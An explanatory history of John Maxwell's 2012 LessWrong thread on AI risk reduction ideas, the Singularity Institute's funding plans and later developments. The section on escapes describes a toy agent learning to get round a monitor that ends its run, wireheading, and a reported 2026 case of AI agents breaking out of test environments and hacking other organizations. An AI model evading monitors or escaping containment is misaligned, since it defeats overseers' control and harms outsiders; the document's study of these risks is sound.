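# John Maxwell's early LessWrong posts on reducing AI risk and organizing Friendly AI research

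## LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and the plans of 2012

John Maxwell is a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about human rationality that became one of the main places for early debate on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Between about 2011 and 2013, under the username John_Maxwell_IV, he asked what people could do about those dangers beyond the plans of the Singularity Institute (SI), a small nonprofit devoted to the problem. His main post on this question was a 2012 thread, *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas*. On LessWrong, "AI risk reduction" meant any action intended to make a catastrophe caused by advanced AI less likely, from proving theorems to handing out scholarships.

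### The forum

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at SI, began posting there about rationality in November 2006, and in February 2009 his posts became the seed material for LessWrong, a community site. This account comes from *User:John Maxwell IV/FAQ*, a draft FAQ about LessWrong that Maxwell kept on the site's wiki. The draft is also a good guide to how people on the site were supposed to behave.

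LessWrong had two sections. Main was slower and more prominent, and was meant for long or carefully researched posts. Discussion was for lighter things, and Maxwell listed among its traditional uses "a question or brainstorming opportunity for the Less Wrong community". The site ran on Reddit's code, and as on Reddit, readers could vote any post or comment up or down. Comments with higher scores could appear more prominently. A user's "karma" was the sum of the scores of their comments and Discussion posts, plus ten times the scores of their Main posts, so a downvote on a Main post took away ten times as much karma as one on a Discussion post. Users needed a few points to start a Discussion thread and 20 to post in Main.

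Maxwell advised readers to vote on whether a comment improved their understanding of the world, even if they disagreed with its conclusion. He made an exception for proposals, which readers could vote up or down according to whether they wanted them carried out. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what the forum would have backed, since a high score on an idea for reducing AI risk might mean that readers wanted someone to carry it out or only that they found it interesting.

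He also warned newcomers to do a lot of homework before posting certain kinds of claims, such as that their god exists or that they had an easy way to make superintelligent AI safe. A brainstorming thread in Discussion let people contribute without that homework, since it asked for ideas that nobody had yet worked out.

When Yudkowsky answered a critic of SI at length in 2012, Maxwell condensed the answer into a page of bullet points and noted at the top that Yudkowsky had endorsed the summary. Maxwell kept writing about AI for years afterwards. One post asked whether language models such as GPT might learn to plan ahead internally. Another, in December 2021, proposed getting an AI to reveal what it knows by having it predict the readings of imaginary sensors. The Alignment Research Center tried to break this idea in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. According to a history on the EA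 Forum, a sister site, LessWrong's activity had fallen to a fraction of its earlier level by 2015, and it recovered only after a relaunch in late 2017.

### The Institute and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran it in 2012, described it in a question-and-answer session on Reddit as "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group", reasoning that AIs are made of mathematics. The institute worked on Friendly AI. The term goes back at least to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), in which he set out to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would produce a benevolent AI. On the forum, "Friendly AI" meant a highly capable AI whose designers had made sure that its goals were good for humans and would stay so. Most people now call this aligned AI. The capital letter marked "Friendly" as a technical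 term, since an AI could have a pleasant manner and still have the wrong goals.

Much of the worry concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. An AGI that could improve its own design might become far more capable than its makers, and people on the forum feared that they would get no second chance to choose its goals. They were therefore interested in theoretical "Friendliness research", which meant working out how to specify good goals, and how to keep them intact through self-modification, before anyone built an AGI.

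SI's usual partner in these discussions was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that studied threats to humanity's survival more broadly. FHI closed in April 2024. SI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and in 2024 it shifted its focus from technical research to policy and public warnings. The best known of these warnings is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

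In 2012 SI had a budget under $1 million a year and faced some pressure to explain itself. That May, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell published a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. After reading a draft, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about SI's past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in SI's writing.

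### Strategy in the open

Muehlhauser had already begun to discuss strategy in public. In March 2012 he opened a series on LessWrong, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, by asking what to do if one accepts both that AI could cause human extinction and that it could be used to build something close to a utopia. More instalments followed in March and April, and another in September 2013. His long list of open questions included how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, which technical problems were too dangerous to discuss openly, and a question from a workshop about whether one could do Friendly AI research on a seastead, a settlement at sea.

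In the replies, people who wanted to reduce AI risk disagreed widely about how to do it. Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote that he thought Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time, and wanted to steer dangerous projects towards "Oracle AI", systems that only answer questions. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor, objected that it is a short step from an oracle to an unfriendly AI but a long way to a Friendly one, because someone still has to solve ethics. Armstrong answered that an oracle would at least allow experiments, whereas the Friendly AI approach had to get its theory right with no chance to test it.

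When asked how worried his colleagues were, Armstrong said that they gave probabilities of 20% to 80% to each of three claims: that AGI is possible this century, that it would then improve itself explosively, and that this would end in disaster. Multiplied together, these came to roughly 10–20%. He was quoting from memory and could not find the original numbers. The estimates help to explain why people in the later discussions treated FHI as an alternative to SI as well as a partner. FHI's researchers took the risk seriously but did not treat AI as the one threat that overwhelmed all others.

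### *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*

The series that prompted Maxwell's thread, Muehlhauser's *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*, had a more practical aim. It was meant to tell donors what their money could buy at SI; Muehlhauser wrote that other organizations would have to speak for themselves. Each instalment was to describe a concrete proposal and estimate its cost. Nine appeared between 25 May and 6 June 2012. Besides the projects described below, they covered strategic research, building a community of researchers, reaching young people talented in mathematics and computer science, and a document of open problems in Friendly AI.

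The first and most expensive of the priced projects was *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, an online encyclopedia that only selected authors could edit. Muehlhauser complained that most research on AI risk had never been written up. Anyone who wanted a clear picture had to read several books and hundreds of articles and posts, fill in the missing steps, and spend dozens of hours talking to the few experts. A wiki would let readers go straight to the point they doubted. Someone who already expected AGI soon could skip the forecasts and read about why confining an AI might fail.

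He listed about 110 articles to be written over two years and gave these estimates:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| SI staff time | 1,920 hours, about $48,000 |
| Remote researchers and writers | $384,000 |
| Design, development and hosting | $30,000 |

That comes to $462,000, or about $4,200 an article. The organization had less than $1 million a year, so the project would have taken at least 23% of its budget for two years. The staff figure also looks wrong. Muehlhauser, who called his numbers ballpark, described 1,920 hours as 80 hours a week for 24 months, but that would be more than 8,000 hours; the total fits 80 hours a month. If he meant 80 a week, the staff cost at the same hourly rate rises to about $208,000 and the cost of the whole project to more than $600,000.

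Readers of the wiki proposal liked the idea but doubted it would work. Some pointed out that many wikis end up abandoned, and others replied that paying the editors should prevent that. Wei Dai preferred that SI's people write up their unpublished ideas as posts or papers, improve LessWrong's existing wiki, and try to turn AI risk into a proper academic discipline. He added that Muehlhauser tended to lay out the basics systematically and then stop before reaching the interesting part. SI did act on the suggestion to improve the existing wiki, and by November 2012 it had created or greatly expanded a set of articles there in preparation for the larger one.

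Kaj Sotala, another contributor, raised the objection that most influenced the series. He wrote that almost any use of money can be made to sound attractive, so a reader cannot judge one project without seeing what else the money could buy. Muehlhauser agreed and offered an alternative in the next instalment.

The approach was to commission papers from established academics. SI would decide on a paper it wanted, approach a few people well suited to write it, and pay a grant in return for publication in one of several journals agreed beforehand. It had just done this with the philosopher Rachael Briggs, who received $20,000 for an introduction to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of rational choice. SI lacked writers and academic standing, and such grants bought some of both. The approach also required SI to know in advance which papers were worth commissioning.

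A cheaper proposal was to write ten-page primers on subjects such as Friendly AI for people who would never read Yudkowsky's collected posts. Muehlhauser estimated that each primer would take 80 hours of the main author's time, $4,000 for research help and $1,000 for design, and that each translation would cost $2,000. Finding writers was a bigger difficulty than money. He said the work needed good writers who knew the subject, and the three he could name, including himself, were busy.

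Other instalments proposed work whose cost was harder to estimate. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* proposed conversations and introductory papers aimed at people who were both very able and working on something close to AGI. Muehlhauser named Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as one such person.

The last instalment, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, gave no cost estimate, though it described the most ambitious goal, a group at SI that would develop a Friendly AI itself. Muehlhauser did not think it obvious that SI should host such a team, but he argued that preparing for one was worthwhile anyway, because it meant running a better organization and finding exceptional people, both of which would be useful under another plan. At the time, SI was still only arranging for a professional bookkeeper, and he counted an office that staff actually used to work together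 among its recent improvements.

He wanted people with mathematical ability at about the level of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist who were also altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and committed enough to turn down a hedge fund job. They also had to be trustworthy, because he thought most of the work would concern the architecture of AI systems, and releasing it to less careful developers could make things worse. He thought the number of people who already met all these criteria might be close to zero. SI would therefore have to find mathematicians first, train them in rationality and AI risk, and give the most promising a three-month trial.

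One commenter on the team proposal noticed that it seemed to include only one philosophically minded member, with the rest mathematicians, and asked who would catch that person's mistakes. The commenter argued that if SI could not recruit a second such person, that was reason enough not to build the team. This seems right to the extent that people feared conceptual errors, which skill in proving theorems does not reliably expose.

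These plans had no obvious role for readers who were neither rich nor Olympiad medallists, and some of them asked for one. In the discussion of the wiki, one person offered to volunteer a large amount of time and complained that SI had not answered earlier messages. Muehlhauser replied that he already had six to eight fairly productive volunteers, and that in his experience an excited email was almost no guide to whether its sender would end up helping. Another commenter thought it should take little effort to find out by giving people small, non-urgent tasks, since plenty of bright people had more time and enthusiasm than money. After the ninth instalment came out, Maxwell wrote to the whole forum that Muehlhauser seemed to have finished and that his ideas were not the only ones available, and asked whether LessWrong could come up with more.

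## Maxwell's brainstorming procedure and his own proposals

Maxwell posted *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas* on 14 June 2012, eight days after Muehlhauser's last instalment and two days after Yudkowsky published a long reply to Karnofsky. It received 19 points. Seven of Muehlhauser's nine instalments scored higher, including the one on a Friendly AI team, which got 39, and Yudkowsky's reply got 152. Muehlhauser linked to the thread from the index of *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction*. The ideas were posted as separate comments with their own scores, so the 19 points mostly show how much readers approved of the exercise itself.

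### The procedure

Maxwell took most of his instructions from *Exploring the Idea Space Efficiently*, an earlier LessWrong post about an imaginary author called Simon, who wants original examples for a calculus textbook. Simon skims other textbooks to avoid their examples, then finds that he can think only of those. The post attributes this to anchoring: the mind starts from ideas it has already met and moves only to similar ones, much as a depth-first search follows one branch of a tree to its end before trying another. This works if there is one best answer and each refinement brings you closer to it, but not if there are many plausible answers and the best one is on a different branch.

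Maxwell first told people to think before reading Muehlhauser's series or the other comments. They were then to list broad categories that covered every place where a solution might be and excluded places where it could not be. Next, they were to split the categories into subcategories, and split those again if that helped, perhaps mapping them on paper. In Simon's case, "jobs" becomes agriculture, teaching, manufacturing and so on. After that, they were to spend more time on the categories that seemed promising. The original post also included a rule, which Maxwell left out of his summary, to move on from an area if it yielded nothing for a minute.

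The steps might apply to AI risk as follows, though this example is not from the thread. Someone first lists the people whose decisions affect the risk: those who build AI, those who pay for it, those who study its safety, governments, the public, and others. They then divide "those who pay for it" into public grantmakers, private foundations, venture investors, companies' own budgets, armed forces, and others, and ask what each could do differently. A grantmaker could change its criteria, and an investor could demand a safety review before investing. Much of the benefit comes from noticing headings with no ideas under them. A person who starts with "persuade grantmakers" and only refines that idea may never consider investors, who were paying for most AGI research, according to one participant in the thread.

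Readers of the original post noticed that the choice of categories could itself be anchored. The author agreed, noting that "personal life" had probably come to mind as the opposite of "jobs", and "engineering" as that of "the natural world". One reader preferred the simpler habit of writing down each solution, declaring that area off limits and thinking again. There was little testing, but one person used the category method to find twenty real-world examples of regression to the mean, which took about three hours, and judged it "neither terrible nor magic".

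The post's most important point for AI risk is in a footnote, where Maxwell warned that the method does little for a problem where you cannot tell whether you are getting closer to a solution. Much of AI risk was like that in 2012. People could list many ways to reduce it but had no good way to rank them, and the advice to "spend more time on the promising categories" assumes they can already tell which ones are promising.

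Later criticism of group brainstorming gives some support to Maxwell's first instruction, which was to think alone before posting. Sheena Iyengar, a business professor, told Fortune in 2023 that brainstorming as usually practised hardly ever produces great ideas, and that this had been well established since the 1990s. Farnam Street's *How You Can Make Brainstorming Better* gives one reason, which is that people who see the group's ideas fixate on them and block out other kinds. Thinking alone first should avoid some of this. The criticism doesn't support the map of categories, which rests on the original post's reasoning and a few personal reports.

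In *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas*, Maxwell also linked to an alternative method that he found harder to summarize, and said that unstructured idea generation was fine too. He encouraged people to post each idea as a separate comment so that readers could vote on each one, and added that this would probably earn them more karma. People who read the forum without posting could send ideas anonymously to Muehlhauser or Maxwell through a feedback form. Maxwell joked that he would post the ideas sent to him and collect the karma himself. At least one suggestion came in anonymously.

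The instruction to avoid existing ideas seems to have worked less well. One proposal opens with Muehlhauser's plan to fund academic papers, another cites his instalment on young talent, and a third deals with ideas SI was already considering. This is unsurprising, since the people most likely to answer such a thread had been following the series.

The format has lasted longer than the method. *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread*, a later LessWrong post, also asks people to put separate ideas in separate comments, in its case so that others can consider each one individually. In *Share AI Safety Ideas*, ank (2025) invited "crazy" suggestions as well as sober ones and asked readers to downvote only clear trolling or spam. This rule makes it easier to post a strange idea, but it also makes the scores an even worse guide to which ideas are bad.

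Four of the proposals in Maxwell's thread concern people outside SI's small staff: AI researchers, the organizations that fund them, amateurs on LessWrong, and well-known scientists. Another participant attributes the proposal for research guidelines to Maxwell. The other three resemble it in style and may also be his, but this is unconfirmed.

### Guidelines for AI researchers

SI had argued that Friendliness research needed to move faster than general AI research. In *Publish AI Research Guidelines*, Maxwell pointed out that some general AI research might bear on Friendliness, some might help in designing a Friendly AI, and some might be useful only for building an unfriendly one. He thought it was probably much easier to persuade researchers to change direction than to quit. SI could therefore publish recommendations, and a researcher choosing between two similarly interesting topics might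 pick the safer one.

Maxwell acknowledged that someone would have to understand every major front of AI research well enough to judge its relevance to Friendliness, and would also need a good idea of which problems had to be solved and what form a Friendly AI might take. He suggested adding some psychological research on persuasion, for instance to help decide whether the document should name the lines of research that seemed especially dangerous or leave them out. Naming them might deter careful people and attract careless ones.

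The second of these requirements seems to me the harder one to get round.

Sorting research by its usefulness for Friendly AI requires knowing roughly what a Friendly AI would look like, which was the main open question in 2012. The guidelines would also have become outdated quickly, because a few months later AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field moved to deep learning.

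SI had tried something related before. Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* as background to a set of "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" (SIAI was an older abbreviation for SI), which recommended design features for people building such a system. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, argued that SI's analysis made a fundamental error by ignoring the role politics would have to play in making AI safe. Maxwell's guidelines were for a wider audience, since most AI researchers were not trying to build a Friendly AI, but his guidelines also relied on people following advice voluntarily.

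In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, published four months before the thread, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) also looked for something between stopping AGI research and letting it run, though they thought that no method was likely to guarantee Friendliness. Both worked at Novamente, a company developing AGI, so their proposals came from the kind of people Maxwell hoped to influence.

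The only commenter who replied to Maxwell said that FHI was already working on guidelines. The commenter believed they might be ready once "Nick's book" (presumably *Superintelligence*, published in 2014) was done, and recalled Bostrom saying that he planned to involve SI.

The closest later equivalent came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, which compiled a survey of research topics that could help make AI beneficial. The survey drew on a workshop about MIRI's technical agenda, and Muehlhauser was among the many people who gave feedback. It was also meant for grant applicants, who had more reason to follow it than people who were only being advised. The institute later interviewed AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Anca Dragan, about the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 list of principles for developing AI. By 2025 staff at AI safety funders were publishing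 lists of projects they wanted someone to take on. These lists are for people looking for safety work, whereas Maxwell wanted to redirect people who were doing other things.

### Persuading grantmakers

*Persuade Grantmaking Organizations that Certain Lines of Research are Dangerous* had a similar aim but targeted research funding. Researchers apply for grants, so if the organizations that award them changed their criteria, the research might change too. The proposer had never been involved in academia and asked whether someone could confirm that funding worked this way.

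Muehlhauser planned to talk to AGI researchers directly, but the proposer gave three reasons why talking to grantmakers might be a better use of time. There are probably many researchers for each grantmaker, so a single successful conversation with a grantmaker has more effect. Grantmakers are less personally invested in the research, so they have less motive to find reasons to continue it. They are also more likely to care about benefiting society as a whole, while a researcher may want status or the pleasure of solving a problem.

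The argument from numbers is weaker than it looks. If researchers can take rejected applications elsewhere, persuading one funder only moves the work to another. Public science funders also tend to have other researchers in the same field review applications, so the plan would still depend on the people it was meant to bypass.

One commenter answered with a list of research that seemed clearly dangerous. It included getting an AI to connect its own computation to the physical hardware it runs on. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, makes no such connection, so it has no reason to protect itself. The list also included defining goals that refer to the real world and preventing "wireheading", in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. The commenter thought useful AI needed none of this and that perhaps only SI was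 doing it. In that case, grantmakers could reduce the risk by refusing to fund SI.

The commenter was hostile to SI, but the point is fair. An AI needs solutions to these problems to pursue good goals in the real world and keep them, but also to pursue bad goals effectively. A grantmaker that simply refused to fund work that makes AI a more capable agent would have to turn down a good deal of Friendliness research. A subtler rule would require the expertise that made Maxwell's guidelines so expensive. SI was also in a poor position to ask funders for more scrutiny, because GiveWell had just scrutinized SI itself. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was only a month old.

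According to another participant in *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas*, most AGI research was funded by private investors, whom new grant criteria would not affect. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, another LessWrong post, discusses Vicarious, an AGI company that had just raised $15 million from Good Ventures and Founders Fund. The post describes a hypothetical in which this leads to $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that went to basic AGI research, it would pay for about 1,500 person-years of work at $100,000 each. Good Ventures' investment is awkward for the proposal because Good Ventures is a philanthropic organization, the sort of funder that the proposer expected to ask what was good for society.

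Good Ventures and GiveWell later created Open Philanthropy, which became one of the largest funders of AI safety research. In an October 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Karnofsky asked MIRI's staff who was doing what. Yudkowsky said that he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. Some grantmakers did come to take AI risk seriously, but they mainly responded by funding safety work. Such funding does little to hold back dangerous research when companies can finance that research themselves, as the leading AI developers now do.

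### Amateur researchers and prizes

Muehlhauser had proposed paying academics to write papers. Another proposal in the thread, "Grow the Cognitive Surplus-Powered AI Risks Research Community", started from the observation that useful research does not have to come from academics. "Cognitive surplus" is the writer Clay Shirky's term for the free time that educated people can put into shared projects. Amateurs on LessWrong were already spending theirs on decision theory and other subjects related to Friendliness.

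Maxwell suggested several ways to encourage amateurs. The Singularity Institute (SI) could offer cash prizes for useful insights or feature them on its blog. It could reply to amateurs' work to show that it regarded the work as legitimate. It could also improve its reading lists and make them easier to find, or sponsor a mailing list and reading group for people who hoped to become Friendly AI programmers.

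A commenter liked the later suggestions much more than the prizes. There was already a supply of interested people, so enabling them would probably achieve more for the money than rewarding them. This seems right for beginners, who cannot win a prize for solving a problem they do not yet understand. However, even the cheap options can take up experts' time, and SI had few experts. It takes an expert to reply well to an amateur's paper, as it does to judge a prize.

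Prizes still became common in AI safety. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize had a pool of $250,000, and another contest offered $100,000 for work on two alignment problems. In remarks collected on the EA Forum page *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, Maxwell wondered whether organizers should budget at least 10–20% of the prize pool for marketing. He would have spent it on advertising where machine learning researchers were likely to see it, such as podcasts and Reddit forums. He also suggested encouraging public submissions, so that the entries would help publicize the contest.

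Maxwell singled out a contest for ideas for machine learning safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that let researchers compare systems. He reasoned that benchmarks had driven much of the progress in AI, and that good ones for safety might draw people away from making AI more capable. He also liked the contest's large prizes and its deadline more than six months away. He had wanted something similar from the guidelines in 2012. A benchmark may serve that purpose better, since researchers can start working on it without first accepting a theory of Friendliness.

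Maxwell had tried a small prize himself, offering up to $1,000 on his LessWrong profile to anyone who changed his mind about something he considered important. He later reported that nobody had taken up the offer, and that looking for the holes in his ideas himself had come to seem more efficient. A profile page is a poor place to advertise a prize, so the result fits his advice about marketing, but the reason may just be that changing someone's mind is a lot of work for an uncertain payment.

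Dan Oblinger, commenting on a different competition, guessed that for every researcher with full-time funding for AI safety, there were ten qualified people with ideas to contribute who would probably never get it. Prizes could involve them cheaply. But he wrote that part-time work tends to stretch over longer periods and needs substantial feedback from full-time researchers to be most valuable. Prizes and the commenter's "enabling" therefore seem to complement each other more than they compete.

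Newcomers now have far more support than a mailing list. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a parallel system outside academia in which young researchers can get training, find funding and publish their work quickly enough to keep up with new AI models. It argues that the field may be solving academia's problems by creating new ones. The 2012 proposal had the same weakness. If SI picked the reading list, judged the prizes and decided which amateurs deserved a reply, newcomers would have good reason to work on the questions SI already liked.

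### Prominent researchers and publicity

SI said it had convinced a few high-profile AI researchers that AGI research was dangerous. *Hire a High-Profile AI Researcher* proposed that SI employ one of them, who would contribute to Friendliness theory and make SI more credible among AI researchers. Alternatively, several such researchers could sign a petition about the dangers of AI. Signing would be a much smaller commitment for each of them, but it would add nothing to the theory.

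In *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, Muehlhauser reported that SI was studying scientists who had dropped a line of research or turned to advocacy because they were concerned about the consequences. Joseph Rotblat had resigned from the Manhattan Project, and Paul Berg had joined a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA. One commenter on the post advised SI to concentrate on the few AI researchers most sympathetic to its position, who could correct its views and tell it how to persuade the rest. SI could get this help without hiring the researchers.

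The proposer worried that either plan might bring unwanted publicity. The proposer (or someone answering for them) later explained that a famous researcher joining SI, or a group of them expressing concern, would make a headline that interested many kinds of reader, and that it was unclear whether encouraging the general public to comment on AI safety was a good idea. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post similarly doubted that negative public opinion would do much more than drive the research underground or make researchers more guarded.

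This worry is a stronger objection to the petition than to the hire, because an organization can recruit someone quietly, while a petition needs publicity to have much effect.

Researchers did eventually sign such petitions. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Shane Legg, whom Muehlhauser had named in 2012 as someone to talk to, also signed. In 2025 Bengio also launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs. Most of the signatories who ran AI companies continued to build more capable systems after signing.

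In 2012, the proposer saw public attention as a reason to hesitate, and publicity has since had some of the bad effects they might have feared. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack that AI safety groups condemned and some members of the public celebrated. It suggests that such violence may have been a foreseeable result of experts sounding the alarm before they had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. But it argues that the movement should have involved the public more, and earlier.

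## What other commenters proposed and disputed

The other ideas in *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas* concerned students, programmers, governments and investors. Some drew objections sharper than the proposals, and one participant rejected SI's whole conception of AI.

### A scholarship that gathers information

Muehlhauser had already written about reaching gifted students in mathematics and computer science. One commenter suggested that SI offer such students a merit scholarship, mainly to collect their applications. Applicants would provide their age, location, schooling, prizes, career plans and letters of recommendation, and complete a basic personality assessment. They would also give their views on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), Friendly AI, SI and FHI. The questions could include some explanation to introduce applicants to these subjects.

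SI could then check whether its outreach was working on the right people. It could also use the list of names to advertise SPARC, a summer programme for talented high-school students. The proposer expected some resentment of the data collection, possible legal problems, and a need for publicity, money and staff. The proposer could not think of another high-school scholarship with this purpose, which seemed a reason for caution, but thought this might be because no other organization wanted to recruit high-school students for a research group.

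Another participant asked readers to imagine how they would feel if a religious organization did this. The participant thought it was fair to use a scholarship to encourage interest in a topic, but that SI should not use one to collect information for its own purposes unless it made that "incredibly clear upfront".

The proposer had unintentionally strengthened this objection by mentioning that they had revealed things in college and scholarship applications that they had never told anyone else. Applicants reveal so much because they want the money, and many of these applicants would be minors. Wanting the money also makes their answers less reliable, since a student who knows that SI is paying has good reason to sound worried about AI. Clear disclosure would deal with much of the ethical problem but would probably make this bias worse.

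A more sympathetic commenter preferred an essay contest that got young people thinking about existential risk, and wanted FHI to run it because of the Oxford name. The proposer doubted FHI would be interested, because it recruited only postdoctoral researchers and had no programmes for students. Essays would give SI less data but would show how an entrant reasons, which matters more to a research group than a personality score.

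### Escapes and simulated societies

Two commenters wanted demonstrations. The first suggested giving an AI a clear role in a slightly sloppy toy model and a lot of computing power, to see whether it would "escape" and reach its goal in some unconventional way. The experimenters would not rig the model in favour of an escape. If one happened anyway, people could cite it instead of the "paperclip maximizer", the standard thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. They could then ask AI developers how they would rule out similar behaviour in the real world, which has far more weaknesses to exploit.

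People on the forum had argued about such escapes before. In *The Friendly AI Game*, a thread already running by March 2011, players proposed goals for a superhuman AI and others explained how each would lead to disaster. One player wanted to run the AI inside a simulated universe and have it assume nothing else existed. Another replied that it might break out anyway, believing it had only found some odd properties of its own universe. The players relied only on arguments, at least some of which an experiment could have tested.

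*AI Risk Demos*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, describes a toy model close to the one the commenter wanted. Stuart Armstrong outlined it in 2015. A learning agent has a limited job on a small grid, and a monitor ends the run once the job is done, but the agent can earn more reward by getting round the monitor. A very simple agent learned to do this after perhaps 100,000 trials. The page points out that an agent able to plan could find the bad strategy without ever having tried it, since viewers might otherwise think that somebody would always notice in time. The grid illustrates the problem well, but Armstrong designed the loophole himself, so the setup favoured this result.

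Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that in summer 2026 AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organizations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations after reaching the internet. Nobody had planned these incidents as demonstrations, and a toy model would have made the point without harming outsiders. But critics of AI developers can now cite the incidents much as the commenter hoped, without first persuading anyone to accept a theory of superintelligence.

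The other demonstration was a programming contest in a simulated society, which its proposer called "pretty half-baked". Each turn, the simulation would pick some agents at random to play a game, which might kill them, create new agents, or attach a tag such as "hungry" or "evil" to them. Every agent would carry norms of the form "in situation X, doing Y is good". Together the norms would amount to a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. New agents would derive their norms from their parents, so that each society evolved norms suited to its own rules.

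Contestants would then write a "God" program that would stand in for a superhuman AI and receive some of the evolved norms as input. In one version, the program would be a utility function, and the organizers would optimize the whole simulated world according to it. In another, it would play in every game, with many more choices than an ordinary agent.

In an invented example, a society evolves the norm that feeding a hungry agent is good. A "God" that maximizes the number of good acts might keep agents hungry so that others can keep feeding them. A contestant who had thought the norm was a safe goal would see it fail. The proposer hoped people would learn this kind of lesson, particularly those with ideas about "value extrapolation", which means working out what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer.

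One suggestion was to give the program only the norms that agents disagreed on. People rarely state what everyone accepts, such as that rocks are not sentient, so a real AI might also have to work without those norms. Another suggestion was to run the same program in societies with different rules, so that contestants could not tailor it to one of them.

The proposer saw a big problem with the contest, which was that many hopeless schemes for Friendly AI would work in the simulation. Agents there are basic objects that a program can look up in a list. In the real world, an AI would have to work out which arrangements of matter are people before it could do anything for them, and it might get this wrong. The proposer thought that someone could design a version in which "God" had no direct access to the agents, but did not explain how. Without that, a win would mean very little, though the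 contest could still expose bad ideas, because a scheme that fails in the easier world is unlikely to work in the harder one.

### Two morality contests

The simpler of the two contests involved a "moral expert system". People would fill in an online form saying what they would do in a set of moral dilemmas, and contestants would write programs to make the same choices people did. Alternatively, a program would be given some of one person's answers and have to predict the rest.

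A supporter argued that a public contest could shift the burden of proof from SI, which had been trying to prove that AGI might be dangerous, to AGI researchers, who ought to be proving that it was safe. Researchers could use the contest to show what their approach could do, and a poor result would be awkward for them. The supporter also thought the contest would be easy to publicize, since anyone can worry about robots in warfare without having heard of an intelligence explosion, and that contestants would probably make some progress on Friendliness. The supporter conceded that a contest easier than the real problem could do harm.

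One sceptic mocked the demand for proof by asking whether someone should also prove that teenagers' texting won't produce a hivemind that gets rid of everyone. Developers can't disprove every imagined danger, so this is a fair reply to a demand for unlimited proof. It is a weaker reply to a demand that developers test for particular failures, which is all a contest could require. The sceptic also thought there were better reasons to call a system safe than how moral it sounded, such as the AIXI model's inability to understand self-preservation.

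The second contest was a "morality Turing test", an idea from the paper *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. A judge would talk about morality with a human and a machine and try to tell which was which. A commenter objected that a psychopath would have no particular difficulty passing, since talking well about morality shows little more than knowledge of it.

The commenter pointed out that a decent machine might also fail, because religious judges could count atheism as a moral defect, or because the machine might spell out an unpleasant consequence of some belief that people hold but prefer not to think through. If the machine is allowed to lie, it might pass only because it lies well. Judges might also fail a machine that has to be honest only because they mistake the usual signals of goodness for goodness itself. The proposer agreed and said the aim was just to get people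 thinking about how to program some moral reasoning, which was far from the hardest part of Friendly AI.

The psychopath objection assumes that someone can correctly judge what is right and remain unmoved by it. Philosophers dispute whether this is possible. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* lists the relation of moral judgments to motivation and action among the difficult questions that such judgments raise. The contest's organizers would not have to settle the matter, because a program can predict other people's moral judgments without making any of its own. The same is true of the moral expert system, which could score perfectly and still have no influence on what an AI does.

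### Audits, certificates and a fund

Another commenter wanted people to lobby governments for AI safety rules like those for nuclear power, chemicals and bioengineering, with official audits of risk. The commenter said audits would create demand for recognized experts on AI risk and force developers to think about safety, even if some did so only to find excuses. The government could certify "safe AI" without banning anything, and grantmakers might then require the certificate or companies might advertise it. The commenter accepted that the standards might not guarantee safety.

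The European Union now has much of this. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and puts the strictest duties on developers of the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access, require safety measures, fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market.

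The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators in these audits ask for source code, the model's numerical weights, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The officially recognized experts the commenter had in mind are outside experts whom the Commission may appoint and keep on a standing list, after considering any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

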